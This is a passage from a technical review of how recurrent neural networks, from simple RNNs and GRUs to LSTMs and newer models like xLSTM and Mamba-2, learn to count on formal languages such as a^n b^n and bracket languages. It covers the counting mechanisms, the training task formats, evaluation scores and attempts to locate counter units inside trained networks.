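z·h + (1 − z)·g = h + s,     so     g = h + s/(1 − z)
```

With z = 0.9 and s = 0.01, the candidate must be 0.1 above the current state for an a and 0.1 below it for a b. When the state reaches 0.9, the candidate for the next a would have to be 1, which a tanh never reaches, so this counter cannot go past 90 steps. It becomes inaccurate well before that because the network computes the candidate as the tanh of a linear function of the state, and the tanh is close to a straight line only near zero.

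The simple RNN is the case z = 0. Let one unit follow h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + s) for an a and h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} − s) for a b. For a small input x, the tanh is about x − x³/3, so each step shrinks the value by about x³/3. On a^n b^n these losses add up to about s²n⁴/6 steps. With s = 0.01 the counter is correct up to n = 13, and with s = 0.001 up to about n = 42. If the a's continue, the counter with s = 0.01 levels off near 0.305, where the tanh removes as much as each a adds. Weiss and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms, saying that training can find a step small enough for the lengths in the training set, but that longer strings push the state out of the range where the counting works.

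Their other objection concerns training. Unlike the LSTM's saturated gates, the GRU's gates and candidate must return to particular values in the middle of their ranges at every step. A small change to the weights in either direction therefore spoils the count.

*Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018) trained two-unit networks on a^n b^n up to n = 10. It then plotted the states of the best GRU and the best LSTM, a variant whose gates can also read the cell state directly, over a string with n = 14, which both handled. The LSTM's state moved by about 0.4 per a and came back in equal steps over the b's. The GRU's state also had one region for the a's and another for the b's, but its steps became visibly smaller with each a.

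Weiss and colleagues also consider a GRU that counts by division. With z = 1/k and a candidate state of zero, each symbol divides the state by k, so its size encodes the count. They object that the GRU could not reverse the division, so counting down would need a second counter. The gate alone cannot reverse it, since z cannot exceed 1. But they also point out that a GRU with z = 0 and r = 1 is a simple RNN, and simple RNNs do learn to reverse this kind of shrinking.

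### Spreading the count over several units

All of this applies to a count held in a single unit, but a network might instead spread the count over several, as a computer does with binary digits. With one digit per unit, ten units could count to 1,023 and thirty could count past a billion, with every unit close to +1 or −1. A counter that large would still have an upper limit, but nobody would reach it in practice.

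In the supplement to their paper, Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple RNN cannot run this counter. They read a positive value as the digit 1 and a negative value as 0. The tanh preserves signs, so each new digit depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the old state plus a term set only by the symbol.

The first proof is for a counter with three digits that goes up by one at every a. It looks at four of the counts, with all units at +1 or −1:

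| Count | State | Next count | Middle unit must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−1, +1, +1) | 4 = 100 | negative |
| 4 | (+1, −1, −1) | 5 = 101 | negative |
| 1 | (−1, −1, +1) | 2 = 010 | positive |
| 6 | (+1, +1, −1) | 7 = 111 | positive |

The states for 3 and 4 are exact opposites. If we add what the middle unit receives in those two cases, the contributions of the old states cancel, leaving twice the symbol's term, so that term must be negative. The states for 1 and 6 are also opposites, and the same addition shows that the term must be positive, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

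This proof has gaps. The cancellation requires unit values of exactly +1 and −1, which a tanh only approaches, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that helper units could avoid it.

The second proof allows any helper units and any values, but it applies to a counter that goes up on one symbol and down on another, as a^n b^n requires. At a count of 1, the up symbol must turn the middle digit on to reach 2 (010), and the down symbol must leave it off to reach 0 (000). The old state contributes the same amount in both cases, so the up symbol's term must be larger. At a count of 3, the up symbol must turn the middle digit off to reach 4 (100), and the down symbol must leave it on to reach 2 (010), so the up symbol's term must be smaller. This is again a contradiction, and it arises in any simple RNN with one layer.

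The result does not cover the GRU, whose gates multiply the state and so let a symbol's effect depend on the count. It also rules out only binary code. A simple RNN can still count exactly with a code in which unit number i is positive whenever the count is at least i. Each unit adds its two neighbours' values, plus 1 for an up symbol or minus 1 for a down symbol, and takes the sign of the total. But this code needs one unit per count, so a network with ten units can count only to ten.

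They also make a simpler argument, which probably matters more for trained networks. Training only on strings with counts up to 100 doesn't teach a network to carry into an eighth binary digit, because those counts need only seven. The same problem arises if the network counts down by adding to a second, "negative" counter and comparing the two. On a long string of brackets, both counters would soon leave the range they were trained on, even if the difference between them stayed small.

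### Simple RNNs count by approaching and leaving fixed points

Simple RNNs learn to count a little, by a different method. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained twenty networks with two hidden units each to predict the next symbol of a^n b^n strings. The activations of both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find a unit whose activation rose with every a.

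The explanation involves fixed points. A fixed point of a symbol is a state that the symbol leaves unchanged. It attracts if repeating the symbol brings nearby states closer to it, and repels if repeating the symbol drives them away. Close to a fixed point, each symbol multiplies the distance by a roughly constant factor, called an eigenvalue. The networks count in four stages:

1. Each a moves the state closer to an attracting fixed point, multiplying the distance by a factor λ_a whose size is below 1. After n a's, the remaining distance is proportional to λ_a^n.
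2. The first b moves the state close to a different fixed point, which repels, and the small distance carries over.
3. Each further b multiplies the distance by a factor λ_b whose size is above 1.
4. If λ_a · λ_b = 1, the distance is back at its original size after n b's. There the state crosses a line set by the output layer, and the prediction changes from b to a, the start of the next string.

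Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, a 2001 book chapter by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, gives the numbers for one such network. Its two units use the logistic function, so their values lie between 0 and 1. The a's pull the state toward a fixed point at (0.44, 0.03) with a factor of −0.775, and the b's push it away from a fixed point at (0.05, 0.41) with a factor of −1.36. The product of the two factors is 1.05. Because both factors are negative, the state jumps to the other side of the fixed point at every step, which is the oscillation Wiles and Elman saw.

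How far a network can count depends largely on how well its factors for a and b match. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, compares four networks with the same design. The last column shows the factor for b that would exactly match the factor for a.

| Network | Correct up to n = | Factor for a | Factor for b | Exact match |
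|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | −1.409 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.136 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.57 |

Networks 2 and 4 oscillate and have nearly matching factors. Networks 1 and 3 approach from one side, which looks more like ordinary counting, but they do much worse. Network 1 has no repelling point. The report's second condition for success is that the attracting point for a must lie in the right place relative to the repelling point for b, so that the first b puts the state at a distance that corresponds to the number of a's.

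Wiles and colleagues also found that oscillating networks usually generalise better. A likely reason is that oscillation leaves more room for error. The output must change at the last b and not before. If the state stays on one side of the fixed point, its distance from that point at the second-to-last b is smaller than the final distance by a factor of only λ_b. If it oscillates, the second-to-last state is on the opposite side, and the previous state on the same side is closer to the fixed point than the final state by a factor of λ_b². For network 2, these margins are factors of 1.46 and 2.1. If we treat each factor as constant, the network's slight mismatch makes the final distance grow by a factor of about 1.6 between n = 1 and n = 16, which exceeds the first margin but not the second.

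The count is thus stored as a distance that shrinks by a constant factor with each a. If the factor is 0.5, a distance that starts at 0.5 disappears in rounding after about 24 a's, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.44 are about 3 × 10^−8 apart. With a factor of 0.775, it lasts for about 65. An additive counter needs one more bit each time the maximum count doubles, but this one loses a fixed amount of precision with every a. A factor closer to 1 slows the loss, but then successive counts are closer together in relative terms and the two factors have to match more accurately.

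### What simple RNNs learned in training

Wiles and Elman trained their networks on 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, most of them short. After one million symbols, nine of the twenty networks handled strings up to n = 7, and one was correct up to n = 11. After two million, four were correct up to n = 12, and one of these reached n = 18 (the paper's discussion gives 21). Small manual adjustments to its weights extended its range to n = 85. After three million symbols, no network was still correct beyond n = 11. Networks that had generalised earlier had lost that ability, and many of them simply predicted the symbol they had just read.

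Wiles and colleagues explain why the solution is so easy to lose. To count far, a network needs factors close to −1, slightly smaller than 1 in size for a and slightly larger for b. A fixed point switches from attracting to repelling at exactly −1, so the best weights lie next to a boundary where the network's behaviour changes completely. Near that boundary the gradients become large and erratic, and a single large update can move the weights away from the solution.

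In 1998, Tonkes and colleagues used hill climbing instead of gradients, making random changes to the weights and keeping a change only if the network's predictions improved. The book chapter reports that this method was stable and that one network went from n = 42 to n = 49 in a single jump.

The method extends to a^n b^n c^n. Wiles and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units that Bodén and Wiles trained on this language. Its recurrent weights change with the input symbol. Each a shrinks one distance by a factor of −0.725. Each b expands that distance by a factor of −1.42 and shrinks a second distance by a factor of −0.762, and each c expands the second distance by a factor of −1.34. During the b's, the network therefore counts down the a's and counts up for the c's, as a counter machine does, but with distances instead of integers. Simple RNNs appeared unable to learn the task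 from gradients, although one with three hidden units learned it by hill climbing.

Related work found more elaborate uses of the same kind of memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained a network on a simple palindrome language. In *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, Rodríguez (2001) found networks that copy and store counts as well as counting up and down. Some stored this information in slight displacements of the state's path. In the 1995 technical report, network 2 had seen only a^n b^n but correctly predicted the end of a few bracket-like strings such as aabaabbb. A few short strings are weak evidence for dynamic counting, though, and each change of direction requires the distance to carry over accurately from one fixed point to the other.

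Whether this is "counting" depends on what one means by the word. Wiles and Elman thought one could not read the current count from the state at any moment, although during the b's one could tell how many remained. In exact arithmetic, though, the distance determines the count. But a search for a unit that rises and falls in equal steps would miss this mechanism, even though the network would be right on every string up to its limit.

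### ReLU networks and LSTMs with coupled gates

If squashing limits the simple RNN, removing it should help. A ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit, so with a recurrent weight of exactly 1 it can add 1 for every "a" in the input.

Counting down is harder because a ReLU unit cannot go below zero. A single unit that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b would end at zero on both aabb and aabbb. Weiss and colleagues therefore use two units per counter, one that counts a's and one that counts b's, and test whether the two counts are equal. This test needs an output network with a hidden layer, since a linear output layer cannot single out a difference of zero. Both counts also keep growing on a long string, even if its brackets never nest deeply.

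Nothing like saturation holds the recurrent weight at 1, either. A weight of 0.9999 makes the count shrink on its own, and a weight of 1.0001 makes it grow. Weiss and colleagues add that ReLU networks are notoriously hard to train because their gradients can explode.

The reverse experiment is to take the LSTM and couple its gates. Some versions set the input gate to 1 minus the forget gate to save parameters:

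```
c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) ∘ g_t
```

If an LSTM's input gate is set to 1 − f, its update is the GRU's with f in place of z, and its cell state is also limited to between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues note that a single dimension of such an LSTM can no longer count without bound. The update equation in the code is therefore a better guide than the cell's name to how a trained network can count.

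Separate input and forget gates alone do not guarantee good counting either. Fun and colleagues gave their GRU these gates so that it could add without forgetting, but it did about as well as the ordinary two-unit GRU, both on its training strings and on longer ones. They suspect that it still counts worse than the LSTM because it has a reset gate and lacks an output gate.

The equations suggest another possible cause. The LSTM applies a tanh to its count before the count reaches the gates, so a count of 300 affects the gates about as much as a count of 5. In the modified GRU, the gates receive the count without a tanh. If a gate has a weight of 0.01 on the counting unit, a count of 300 changes the gate's input by 3. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the modified GRU struggled even with its training strings, which had at most ten a's.

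### The 2026 comparison of newer recurrent models

The same questions have come up again for recurrent models that compete with transformers. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the group that developed xLSTM, compares Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. All three keep a matrix as their memory. At each step they multiply it by a forget gate and add a new value vector, stored under a key vector.

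Hartl and colleagues use the update equations to predict which models will count well. xLSTM has separate input and forget gates, so it should. Mamba-2 computes both gates from the same number, and Hartl and colleagues expect it to have the GRU's difficulty. Gated DeltaNet first removes part of what it has already stored under the current key. In the direction of that key, its update is

```
new = f·(1 − i)·old + i·value
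```

and with f = 1 this is the GRU's weighted average, with z = 1 − i.

Mamba-2 is only loosely comparable to a GRU. Its equations, as Hartl and colleagues give them, imply f = e^(−a·i), where i is the amount it adds and a is a learned parameter. With a = 0.0001, the model can keep 99.99% of its memory and still add a full step of 1, whereas a GRU that keeps 99.99% can add only 0.0001. Mamba-2 can therefore come close to an LSTM counter if it learns a small enough value of a.

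Hartl and colleagues trained small two-layer models on three counting tasks: a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Majority, in which the model must identify the more frequent symbol. Training sequences had up to 128 symbols, and test sequences had 128, 512 or 2,048. The table gives the best of five training runs at lengths 512 and 2,048. "Mixed xLSTM" combines the matrix layers with layers whose gates also take the previous hidden state as input, as in the original LSTM.

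| Model | a^n b^n | a^n b^n c^n | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, matrix layers only | 0.963 / 0.892 | 0.984 / 0.932 | 0.982 / 0.763 |
| Mixed xLSTM | 0.943 / 0.834 | 0.997 / 0.716 | 0.975 / 0.742 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.852 / 0.241 | 0.808 / 0.443 | 0.800 / 0.366 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.993 / 0.820 | 0.805 / 0.322 | 0.717 / 0.268 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.993 / 0.983 | 0.582 / 0.233 | 0.776 / 0.317 |

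At length 128, every score was at least 0.98 except Mamba-2's 0.839 on a^n b^n c^n. Hartl and colleagues call these scores accuracies, but they are probably rescaled so that guessing scores 0. Some models score below 0.02 on a parity task in the same experiment, where guessing would be right half the time.

The results on a^n b^n c^n and Majority fit the additive explanation well. Both versions of xLSTM do far better than the other models at length 2,048. Mamba-2 also does badly on all three tasks, as predicted, although its equations would allow it to do better.

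If overwriting prevented counting, both versions of Gated DeltaNet should have failed on a^n b^n, but they did not. The version with negative eigenvalues, which can reverse the sign of stored content as well as shrink it, has the best score at length 2,048, with 0.983 against 0.892 for xLSTM. The ordinary version nearly matches the mixed xLSTM. However, the version with negative eigenvalues has the lowest score of all on a^n b^n c^n, so it may have solved a^n b^n without a general counter. The 0.983 could also have come from a single lucky run, because the table shows only the best of five runs.

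Even xLSTM does not count exactly. Its normaliser, which divides the stored sum by a running total of the input gates, may be part of the reason. If those gates are constant, the output is the count divided by the length of the string, so one surplus b gives an output of 1 after one symbol but only about 0.0005 after 2,048. Number format may also matter, since Hartl and colleagues trained in bfloat16. If the memory is in that format, a counter with steps of 1 cannot go above 256, but a^n b^n at length 2,048 requires a count of 1,024.

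## Choosing the training task, the strings and the score

Before training an LSTM to count, an experimenter has to decide what the network should output, which strings it sees and how to score its answers. These decisions affect both the result and how to interpret it. For example, under one common score, a rule that ignores the count beats an LSTM that is off by three when counting to a thousand.

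### Three task formats

On the string aabb, the usual formats ask for these outputs:

| Format | After a | After aa | After aab | After aabb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | | | | accept |
| Set prediction | a or b | a or b | b | end |
| Language modelling | a 0.7, b 0.3 | a 0.7, b 0.3 | b 1 | end 1 |

In set prediction, the network has one sigmoid output for each symbol and one for the end of the string. The target for "a or b" is therefore 1, 1, 0, and an output above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the symbol may come next. In language modelling, the 0.7 and 0.3 come from the random process that Lan and colleagues used. The network is not given these probabilities and has to learn them over many strings from the symbols that actually came next (here a, b, b and the end).

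Only recognition uses strings outside the language, such as aabbb with the target "reject". A network can succeed at set prediction or language modelling without being trained on any invalid strings, so training places no constraint on its output after aabbb.

A network trained to predict which symbols can come next can be turned into a recogniser, and *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* describes how. The recogniser reads the string one symbol at a time and rejects it if a symbol is not in the set predicted just before it. It accepts the string if the set predicted after the last symbol includes the end of the string. This works without any training on invalid strings because the first illegal symbol always follows a valid prefix. If the predicted sets are right at every step of aabb, the recogniser also rejects aab, aabbb and aaba. But the trained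 network has no part that detects an illegal symbol and remembers it. Sarrof and colleagues need an extra layer for this in their models, whereas a network trained on recognition has to learn it.

Many experiments skip this conversion. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) counts a string as accepted if every predicted set matches the true one, and Suzgun and colleagues use the same rule in their 2019 work on Dyck-1. Both studies tested only valid strings, so "accepted" means the network predicted a valid string without a mistake.

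Set prediction also gives the network much more help than recognition, with twelve labels for aabb instead of one. The target switches from b to the end exactly when the counter reaches zero, so the network receives the result of the zero test at every b. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that the sets also contain information about strings outside the training data. For example, the target "a or b" after aa shows that some valid string begins with aaa. But Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* that learning finite automata from these labels is still computationally hard in the worst case, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

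Recognition has its own weakness, because a network can succeed at it without counting. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 a's and b's, only 21 have no a after a b. If the experimenter draws invalid strings at random, a network that checks only the order of the symbols will misjudge about one in 50,000 of them. Including near-miss strings such as a^9 b^11 removes this shortcut.

### The lengths of the training strings

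In language modelling, the correct probabilities for the next symbol depend on the distribution of string lengths. Suppose n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 50. After k a's, the probability that a b comes next is 1/(51 − k), which is 0.02 after the first a, 0.5 after the 49th and 1 after the 50th. A network that learned these probabilities perfectly would assign zero probability to a 51st a. Lan and colleagues' process avoids this because the probability of a b stays at 0.3 however many a's have come before.

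In set prediction, the distribution of string lengths doesn't change the targets, only how often the network trains on each n. In 2018, Suzgun and colleagues measured this effect on a^n b^n and on its three-letter and four-letter versions, which add equally many c's and then equally many d's. They trained single-layer LSTMs on 1,000 strings per epoch. After every epoch, they froze the weights, tested n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the network had failed five times, and recorded the n of the first and fifth failures. They ran each setting ten times with different initial weights.

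They compared four distributions of n between 1 and 50. Their formulas give these shares of very short and very long strings:

| Distribution | n from 1 to 5 | n from 46 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% |
| U-shaped | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly short | 40% | 0.004% |
| Mostly long | 0.004% | 40% |

The uniform distribution gave the best results on all three languages. On the three-letter and four-letter languages, the U-shaped distribution also did better than the two lopsided ones. On average, the networks first failed beyond n = 50 under every distribution except "mostly long", where they failed on some short strings of the same two languages. They failed on these because a set of 1,000 mostly long strings will usually contain none with n of 5 or less, as the table shows.

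They also varied the range of n, using 1 to 30, 1 to 50 and 50 to 100. Networks trained on longer strings generally handled larger n. Those trained on 50 to 100 also handled most of the shorter, unseen strings of a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, but they always failed on a^n b^n c^n at n = 1. That string, abc, is a special case because its first b is also its last, so b alone is never the right prediction.

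Suzgun and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3 and 36 hidden units for a^n b^n. For the other languages they started from 2 and 3 units and again went up to 36. Larger networks learned faster, and their failure points varied less from epoch to epoch, but they did not necessarily count further. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that several units share the counting in a large network. If so, a large network is a poor choice for finding a single counter unit, even though it trains more smoothly.

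### Three scores that can disagree

Whole-string accuracy is the share of test strings on which every output is right. Accuracy on predictable symbols is the share of single outputs that are right, counted only where the string so far allows one continuation. On a^n b^n, that is from the first b onward. Language-modelling experiments need this restriction because no model can predict whether another a will follow. The first point of failure can mean either the first position in a string at which the output is wrong or the first n for which any output is wrong.

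One of the 36-unit LSTMs of Suzgun and colleagues shows how far these can diverge. On a^1000 b^1000, it predicted the end of the string after the 997th b, three symbols too early, and kept predicting it. Compare it with a rule that allows a or b after every a, and only b after every b:

| Score on a^1000 b^1000 | LSTM | Rule without a count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole string correct | no | no |
| Predictable symbols correct | 997 of 1,000 | 999 of 1,000 |
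| First wrong output | after the 997th b | after the 1,000th b |

The rule scores higher than the LSTM on two measures and ties on the third, although it never predicts the end of any string. Testing every n from 1 upward reverses the ranking, because the rule already fails at n = 1. If the LSTM behaves like a single counter, an error of three steps at n = 1,000 implies that it first fails near n = 170 if the error comes from step mismatch, or near n = 400 if it comes from leak. Its whole-string accuracy over n = 1 to 1,000 would then be roughly 17% or 41%, respectively, compared with 0% for the rule.

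The same LSTM would score 100% on a test that stopped at n = 100, so whole-string accuracy means little without the range of lengths tested. The first n with an error can also mislead, because a network that fails only at n = 1 gets the worst possible value, so Suzgun and colleagues also record the fifth failure.

### Training networks directly as recognisers

Butoi and colleagues argue that experiments meant to test claims from formal language theory should train networks to accept or reject strings, because the theory classifies machines that do this. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages, using 10,000 strings of 0 to 40 symbols for each language, and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols. About half the strings were invalid. They made each invalid string either by drawing random symbols or by making a few random edits, usually one or two, to a valid string.

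They also compared two validation sets, one with strings of up to 40 symbols and one with strings of up to 80. Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set and differ on longer strings. With short validation strings, the architecture and the training method alone determine which rule the network learns. Longer validation strings influence this only weakly, because they never enter the gradient. They affect only when the learning rate drops, when training stops and which weights the experimenter keeps.

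The benchmark contains neither a^n b^n nor Dyck-1, and a finite automaton can handle its bracket language because the maximum depth is three. Two of its languages, Majority and Bucket Sort, need counters but nothing more powerful. Majority contains the binary strings with more 1s than 0s. Bucket Sort contains strings such as 45134#13445, where the digits before the marker are repeated after it in sorted order, so a machine has to compare five counts. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either language.

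| Language and score | LSTM | Simple RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, mean of 10 runs, short validation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Majority, best of 40 runs, long validation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Bucket Sort, mean of 10 runs, short validation | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Bucket Sort, best of 40 runs, long validation | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The higher scores with long validation come mainly from taking the best run instead of the mean. For LSTMs trained on recognition alone, choosing the version that did better on strings of 80 symbols hardly helped with strings of 500. Their mean score rose from 0.939 with short validation to 0.943 with long validation on Majority, and from 0.688 to 0.700 on Bucket Sort.

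The LSTM outperforms the other networks on Majority, as expected from its additive memory, but the task does not require an exact count. In a valid string of 400 symbols, the difference between the number of 1s and the number of 0s is equally likely to be any even number from 2 to 400. A network that underestimated this difference by ten would still accept 97.5% of these strings.

Butoi and colleagues were surprised that the simple RNN did better on Bucket Sort, but their full results suggest an explanation. The best simple RNN scored 0.962 on its training strings, 0.954 on new short strings and 0.957 on the long test. Its error rate was about the same at every length, which looks more like the result of a rule that ignores some of the counts than of a counter that drifts. One of the LSTMs scored 0.999 on its training strings and got every validation string of up to 80 symbols right, but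 scored only 0.605 on the long test. It had probably learned something closer to the real task, but in a form that failed on longer strings.

Adding set prediction, language modelling or both as extra training goals on the valid strings did not help consistently, and recognition alone was most often the best choice. On Bucket Sort with short validation, adding both lowered the LSTM's mean from 0.688 to 0.554.

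### How many runs, and which one to report

Two networks with the same design, data and training loss can count to very different lengths. When Suzgun and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n in 2018, all ten reached a similar loss, but each first failed at a different n. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a method, and the loss does not show which run counts best.

The best run shows whether training can produce a good counter at all, but its score depends heavily on the number of runs. If one run in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five runs, 65% with ten and 98.5% with forty, so a best-of-five and a best-of-forty are not comparable. Comparisons between best runs can also be unstable. In the Bucket Sort results, one LSTM with short validation scored 0.967, higher than any simple RNN, but the "best of 40" row leaves it out because that row covers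 only long validation.

The median shows what to expect from training one network. In the 2019 experiments on Dyck-1, the best GRU got 95.58% of the long test strings right, the median GRU 84.38% and the worst 67.68%. A mean can hide such a spread, or be a score that no network came close to. On Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, Butoi and colleagues report a mean of 0.705 for one group of ten LSTMs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Four perfect networks and six at chance would give almost exactly these figures, with a median of about 0.5.

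A method that fails a quarter of the time will still succeed in ten runs out of ten about once in eighteen tries, so even a perfect record over ten runs leaves some doubt. Choosing a run by its validation loss can also mislead. Butoi and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on Bucket Sort with recognition alone and short validation, and the one with the lowest validation loss scored 0.546 on the long test, compared with a group mean of 0.688.

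## Finding the counter in a trained LSTM

A network's score on long strings doesn't show how it arrives at its answers. Researchers looked for the counter inside trained LSTMs in three groups of experiments, the first in 2001 and 2002, the second in 2018 and the third in 2019. Nearly all of their evidence comes from plots of the cell state, in which a value rises and falls with the count. They skipped most of the further steps needed to show that the network uses that value as its count.

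### The first LSTM counters

In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, the LSTM was the first recurrent network to learn a context-sensitive language, a^n b^n c^n. Bodén and Wiles had already tried with a different recurrent network, trained on strings with n up to 10, but their best networks only reached n = 12, and only in 8% of trials.

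*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment with a network of two memory cells. Unlike standard LSTM cells, these have peephole connections, extra weights through which the gates read the cell state directly. They also omit the tanh on the candidate, so a single step can be any size. According to Weiss and colleagues, peepholes let a network compare two large counts reliably, which the tanh otherwise prevents.

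Gers and colleagues trained networks on set prediction using valid strings. After every 1,000 training strings, they froze the weights and tested the network on n up to 500. Ten networks trained with n from 1 to 10 were correct up to n = 28 on average, and the best reached 52. Training with n up to 40 was enough to predict correctly on every test string up to the limit of 500.

They then trained the same design with an extended Kalman filter, which bases each weight change on a running summary of everything the network has seen. With one setting of the filter, training on n from 1 to 10 gave an average reach of 434, compared with 28 for gradient descent, and a best of 2,743. With another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000. The filter needed about 2,000 training strings, while gradient descent needed at least 20,000, but the filter took over twenty times as much computation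 per string.

Gers and colleagues interpret the trained cells as two counters. One goes up on a and down on b, and the other goes up on b and down on c. When a c arrives, the first cell's input gate closes and its forget gate resets the counter to zero.

They add that a counter of this kind takes slightly smaller steps up than down. This step mismatch helps if the output changes when the cell's value passes zero, because equal steps would leave the value exactly on that threshold after the last b. With steps of +0.99 and −1, the value is 1 − 0.01n one symbol before the end and −0.01n at the end, so it crosses zero at the correct b for every n up to 99. For this to work up to n = 500, the two steps must differ by less than 0.2%.

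It isn't clear how much peepholes contribute to such long counts. Fun and colleagues trained two-unit LSTMs on a^n b^n with n up to 10. Two of their twenty networks with peepholes were still correct at n = 100,000, when testing stopped, while the best ordinary LSTM reached 32. The other peephole networks averaged 18, slightly below the ordinary LSTM's average of 19.25. Peepholes seem to let a network learn a nearly exact counter, but not to make that likely.

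cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, an informal re-run from 2026 with a modern optimiser, found a similar range for a^n b^n c^n. Its five peephole networks, trained to n = 10, reached between 18 and 29.

### Ten dimensions, one or two of them counting

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained standard one-layer, ten-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to accept or reject whole strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for a^n b^n and n = 50 for a^n b^n c^n.

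| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | correct up to n = 256, then accepts one b too many instead | accepts one b too many from n = 39 and two too many from n = 98; rejects correct strings from n = 199 |
| a^n b^n c^n | correct up to n = 100, then also accepts one b too many; rejects correct strings from n = 121 | already accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects correct strings from n = 64 |

The GRU's errors on a^n b^n begin well inside its training range, although Weiss and colleagues trained each network until it was perfect on a validation set. The way they generated invalid strings may explain this. They drew the numbers of a's and b's independently. If they drew both uniformly from 1 to 100, only about 0.6% of invalid strings have exactly one extra b and at least 39 a's, so the validation set could easily have contained too few of these to reveal the problem.

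They also built a harder test of 1,000 strings per language, in which the number of each symbol differed from a common n by at most two. The LSTM scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If the differences were uniform over the integers from −2 to 2, only 20% of the a^n b^n strings and 4% of the a^n b^n c^n strings would be valid, so a network that rejected every string would score 80% and 96%. The GRU would then have done worse than that network on a^n b^n c^n.

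The case for a counter rests on plots of all ten dimensions of each network's state. On a^100 b^100 c^100, two dimensions of the LSTM's cell state count as the two-counter machine requires, though with a slight imprecision already visible. On a^1000 b^1000, some of the GRU's dimensions may count within a bounded range, but they become erratic at about step 1,750, far beyond the lengths the GRU can handle.

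The LSTM gets a^1000 b^1000 wrong, but its plot still looks clean because an error of a few steps is too small to see on an axis that goes up to 1,000.

### Brackets, from one counter to six

In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues turned to bracket languages to test whether LSTMs could also learn dynamic counting. They trained the networks on 10,000 strings (30,000 for Shuffle-6) and tested them on 5,000 strings of up to twice the training length. The networks had three units for Dyck-1, four for Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, and eight for Shuffle-6. The table gives the median share, over ten runs, of long test strings on which each type of network was right at every step.

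| Language | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs made no mistakes and the tenth got one string wrong. Results on Shuffle-6 varied more, from 82.92% to 99.72%.

The rows for Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 come close to a controlled experiment. Suzgun and colleagues report that they generated the strings for both with the same Dyck-2 grammar, and the networks had the same size. Only the targets differed, and the LSTM's accuracy fell from 99.35% on Shuffle-2 to 0.20% on Dyck-2. The median Dyck-2 LSTM got only 35.82% of its training strings right, so the failure was not limited to long strings.

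The shared grammar never produces crossed brackets such as `([)]`, so the high Shuffle-2 score does not cover the strings that distinguish Shuffle-2 from Dyck-2.

The single-unit Dyck-1 network gives stronger evidence of a counter than the Shuffle-6 plot, in which six of eight units followed the bracket depths. The Dyck-1 network's only cell-state entry rises at each opening bracket and falls at each closing one. Its only other memory, the hidden state, is confined between −1 and 1, so the network has nowhere else to keep a large count. Two units were enough for Shuffle-2.

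In another experiment, they trained a four-unit LSTM to predict the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it soon did so perfectly. Its cell state looked like a complicated form of counting. Two counters are enough for this task because, when only the last bracket is missing, only one of the two types still has a bracket open. A perfect score on this task is therefore not evidence that the network has a stack.

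### From a plot to a measured counter

It takes six steps to get from a plot that suggests a unit is a counter to establishing that it is one. The early studies mainly took the first step. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) went further in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* by changing the count inside trained networks.

| Step | Gers and colleagues | Weiss and colleagues | Suzgun and colleagues | Grant and colleagues |
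|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the state | described it in words | yes | yes, beside the true depths | yes |
| Fit it to the count | no | no | no | fitted a direction across many units |
| Separate count from position | by the fall on later symbols | by the fall over the b's | found units that track length | by the fall in the response |
| Inspect the gates | described the reset | blamed incomplete saturation, without gate values | no | no |
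| Remove the unit | no | no | no | no, replaced values instead |
| Change the count by a known amount | no | no | no | yes |

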